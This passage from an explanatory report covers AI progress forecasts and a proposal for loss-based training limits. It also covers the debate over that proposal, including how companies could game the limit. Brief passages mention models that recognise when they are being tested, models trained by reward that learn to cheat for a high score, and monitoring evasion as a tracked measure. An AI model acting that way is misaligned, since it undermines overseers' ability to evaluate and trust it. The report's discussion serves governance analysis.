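behind. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only about three months behind the best closed models available to the public.

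The largest site matters less than it seems because few models need one that large. Horinger, running at 30% of peak speed, could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about seven weeks, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less compute than that. Colossus 2 could complete the same run in three or four days, but it would produce the same model. Labs behind the leaders can also save compute through distillation and published methods.

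The three-month gap may be an underestimate, since American companies also have stronger unreleased models. The gap could also grow. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put Huawei's total computing output at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls, immature chips and a crackdown on distillation. A shortage of chips limits how many experiments researchers can run and how many customers a company can serve. National totals are therefore better evidence of how much AI a country can use than of how good its best model is.

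### Time horizons derived from compute growth

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Compute also grew exponentially in those years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines what would happen to the time horizon if compute grew more slowly.

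Their model has two equations. The first makes the time horizon Y depend on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the methods A:

Y = F(A × C).

The second describes how researchers improve the methods:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ is how much extra experiments help, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. For efficiency, A, to grow at a steady rate, the extra experiments must exactly offset the increasing difficulty, which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as E. Steady growth in compute therefore produces steady growth in efficiency.

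If training and experiments each take a constant share of a company's compute, the two equations combine into

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute,

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises for each 1% of extra effective compute. Since both the time horizon and compute had grown at constant rates, Whitfill and his co-authors concluded that γ must be constant too. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a doubling would take 14 months instead of seven. Getting from tasks of one hour to tasks of one working month, about 167 hours, takes 7.4 doublings. That would take 4.3 years at the old rate and 8.6 at the new one.

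They tested the claim about γ on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but were built with much the same methods. If the claim is right, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope. A single slope explained 91% of the variation among 30 data points, and 95% after a correction for models trained with an inefficient balance of size and data. This is reasonable support over about four orders of magnitude. However, they inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, the lines flattened somewhat at the top, and they didn't consider the test decisive.

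The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute up to 2030, which imply growth at about the old rate until about 2028 and slower growth afterwards. In the model, AI then completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. The delay for 80% reliability is longer, at seven years, because models reach that harder milestone later and so more of the progress towards it has to happen in the slow period.

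### The assumption about research labour

The size of these delays depends on the assumption that compute for experiments is researchers' only scarce resource. More or better researchers make no difference in the basic model, which therefore excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own methods faster and faster without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this is contestable, and that the forecast holds only until such a feedback loop begins.

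An appendix adds labour to the second equation. The result stays the same if growth in the number of researchers slows along with growth in compute, which is plausible as long as both depend on the same budget. The result changes if AI supplies the labour.

Suppose that compute and better methods contributed equally to past progress, one unit each. This fits their estimate that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, close to the growth of compute. Suppose too that labour has a weight of 0.55 in research and experiments 0.45, as in Tadepalli's model. Now let the growth of compute fall by half while AI makes research labour grow twice as fast as before. Progress is then

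0.5 + (0.45 × 0.5) + (0.55 × 2) ≈ 1.8 units,

compared with 2 before the slowdown. The basic model would give 1. With these invented but moderate numbers, the slowdown costs about a tenth of the pace instead of half.

In its assessment of Anthropic, METR attributed most of the company's recent acceleration to AI that helps with research, which is evidence that labour does matter. The other premise, that the time horizon grows at a constant rate, has also become doubtful. *METR Time Horizons* gives an updated estimate that the time horizon of recent models doubles about every 3.5 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year. Epoch AI also found a faster trend among reasoning models, but warned that its evidence came mostly from programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

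The forum post *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* offers an explanation for the faster growth in time horizons that would be consistent with the compute-based forecast. Developers had recently increased reinforcement learning from a small part of training until it used almost as much compute as pretraining. They can't repeat that jump, so the faster trend might end and leave AI less than a year ahead of the old trend. Total training compute would not show this change in how developers used it. The explanation would be wrong if time horizons kept growing at the faster rate well after reinforcement learning had caught up with pretraining.

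### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published a timeline model in December 2025 that centres on AI's role in AI research. It also relates the time horizon to effective compute. But in the model, progress in methods depends on compute for experiments, the labour of writing and running them, and "research taste", which is skill at choosing experiments worth running. AI first takes over the programming and later improves research taste. Each gain leads to better methods, which lead to more capable AI.

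In this model, a slowdown in chips delays progress but doesn't halve it, because AI can partly make up for the experiments that can't be run. How much it can make up for is a matter of judgment. Making programmers ten times as productive helps little if they spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. But better research taste can replace a lot of compute if a good researcher can learn as much from one experiment as a mediocre one does from ten.

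The forecasters also have to decide what time horizon an AI needs before it can replace a company's programmers. METR's tasks are tidier than most real projects, so the answer could be a month or several years. Going from one month to three years takes a little over five doublings, which moves the date by about 18 months if the time horizon doubles every 3.5 months, and by three years if it doubles every seven months. The model predicted full automation of programming several years later than the group's previous one. Chips had little to do with the change, which came mainly from the forecasters becoming less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before then.

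### Pachocki's case for loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its pretraining losses since GPT-3.5, with an essay by its chief scientist, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argued that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from training a network to predict, or equivalently compress, an enormous amount of data, and that most other techniques harness what the network has learned. Pachocki concluded that progress in prediction should be the best guide to progress in AI.

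His measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative logarithm. The loss is the average of this value over every token. OpenAI uses its own private code as the test text because models can't have memorized unpublished text.

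People at OpenAI had for some time equated lower loss with greater intelligence. In the interview about *GPT 4.5*, one of them joked that "a model is its monorepo loss", meaning its loss on the company's shared store of code. The interview also includes the line "Lower test loss means greater intelligence".

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki gave a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and wrote that a model at about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking mathematics. At these losses, a model typically assigns the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. He expected further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, where the probability is about 50%.

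Pachocki didn't claim to know what those abilities would be. In a paragraph quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he extrapolated the window from recent progress and admitted that researchers might not yet be testing for the abilities. He also expected it to become harder to check whether models are safe, because models would more often recognize that they were being tested. He therefore proposed common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that companies would not cross until they could monitor AI better.

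This is a sensible reason for caution, but as a forecast it has the same gap as many earlier ones. No formula connects a loss of 0.70 to any particular ability. Pachocki knew which abilities appeared near 0.76 because OpenAI had already trained and tested the model. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reported Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

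### The sevenfold acceleration

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. They fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

When OpenAI reaches Pachocki's window depends heavily on the choice of line. At the faster rate, falling from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months, and falling to 0.68 takes about six. At the older rate, the same declines would take 2.7 to 3.6 years.

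Surprisingly, AI improved enormously during the slow period. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between must have come from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and other work after pretraining.

Part of the flatness may come from OpenAI's new tokenizer for GPT-4o, the program that cuts text into tokens. Some readers worried that the chart doesn't correct for this change. A tokenizer that produces fewer, longer tokens makes each one harder to predict. If the new tokenizer cut the number of tokens by 5%, the loss of a model that predicted the text exactly as well as before would rise from 0.91 to 0.96. Without a correction, the chart would hide real improvement in the early years and exaggerate the acceleration afterwards.

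The philosopher Toby Ord raised the broader doubt that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement, partly because recent models train on more code and OpenAI tests them on code. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had little held-out text. However, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured open-weight models on recent code, web pages and miscellaneous text, and the three sets of losses agreed closely. OpenAI's models could still be different, but an emphasis on code alone probably doesn't explain a sevenfold change.

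### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his company's loss curve. He called loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, most importantly that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. He compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists.

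| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

Epoch AI believes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, which would explain why the two models have equal losses. If so, o1 gained its extra 15.5 points without further pretraining. That is almost as much as the 16.6 points Epoch AI estimates the frontier gains in a year.

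The table also gives some support to Pachocki. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without reasoning at length first, and the one with the lower loss scores ten points higher. Loss therefore seems informative when developers treat their models similarly after pretraining. But a given fall in loss doesn't always bring the same gain in capability, so a sevenfold acceleration in loss is no reason to expect the same acceleration in ability. If a fall of 0.028 always brought ten points, the recent fall of 0.156 a year would add about 56 points a year, more than three times the frontier trend.

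Kaplan also objected that developers can change the loss through their training choices and the format of the test. He thought a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes his warning that this "may be a more dangerous path". The concern is reasonable because models trained by reward sometimes learn to cheat for a high score, but Kaplan called his evidence preliminary.

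He preferred to track several measures together: general capability, how well models evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This fits the evidence better than loss alone, but it is harder to turn into a rule because companies would have to agree on each measure and on what to do when one rises faster than the others.

### How much a limit on loss would slow AI

Ivanov estimated the effect of a limit using data on 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a formula that predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress would have continued if the loss had stayed fixed.

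If the same is true of the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75% of the original speed. Companies that couldn't improve pretraining would move staff and chips to other work, which could make the slowdown smaller than the historical figures suggest. But later training might run out of easy gains without better pretrained models to start from.

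Companies would also need a common scale. Each now measures loss on its own code with its own tokenizer, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not the levels. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 9. If one tokenizer divides the passage into 10 tokens and the other into 13, the average loss per token is 0.90 for the first model and 0.69 for the second, which is inside Pachocki's window. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would stop Anthropic first. OpenAI staff correctly replied that the adjustment is easy, since companies can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead.

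Deliberate manipulation of the loss is harder to prevent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss on that text would be infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this at once, but a company could use subtler methods, such as training on data that makes the model slightly worse at predicting the test text and nothing else.

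They also worried that companies would keep inventing better methods while the limit was in force. If efficiency improved threefold during a one-year pause, a company could triple its effective compute as soon as the pause ended, without buying more chips. A thief or a defector could do so earlier. They thought existing pretrained models might be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build smarter systems within the limit.

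Larsen and colleagues still supported the proposal, because a delay is useful even if companies catch up later and an imperfect standard can be improved. They wanted a reasonable third party to judge compliance and thought it could easily assemble a shared test set. The third party would have to keep the test set secret from the companies, since a model trained on it can achieve a low loss by memorizing it.
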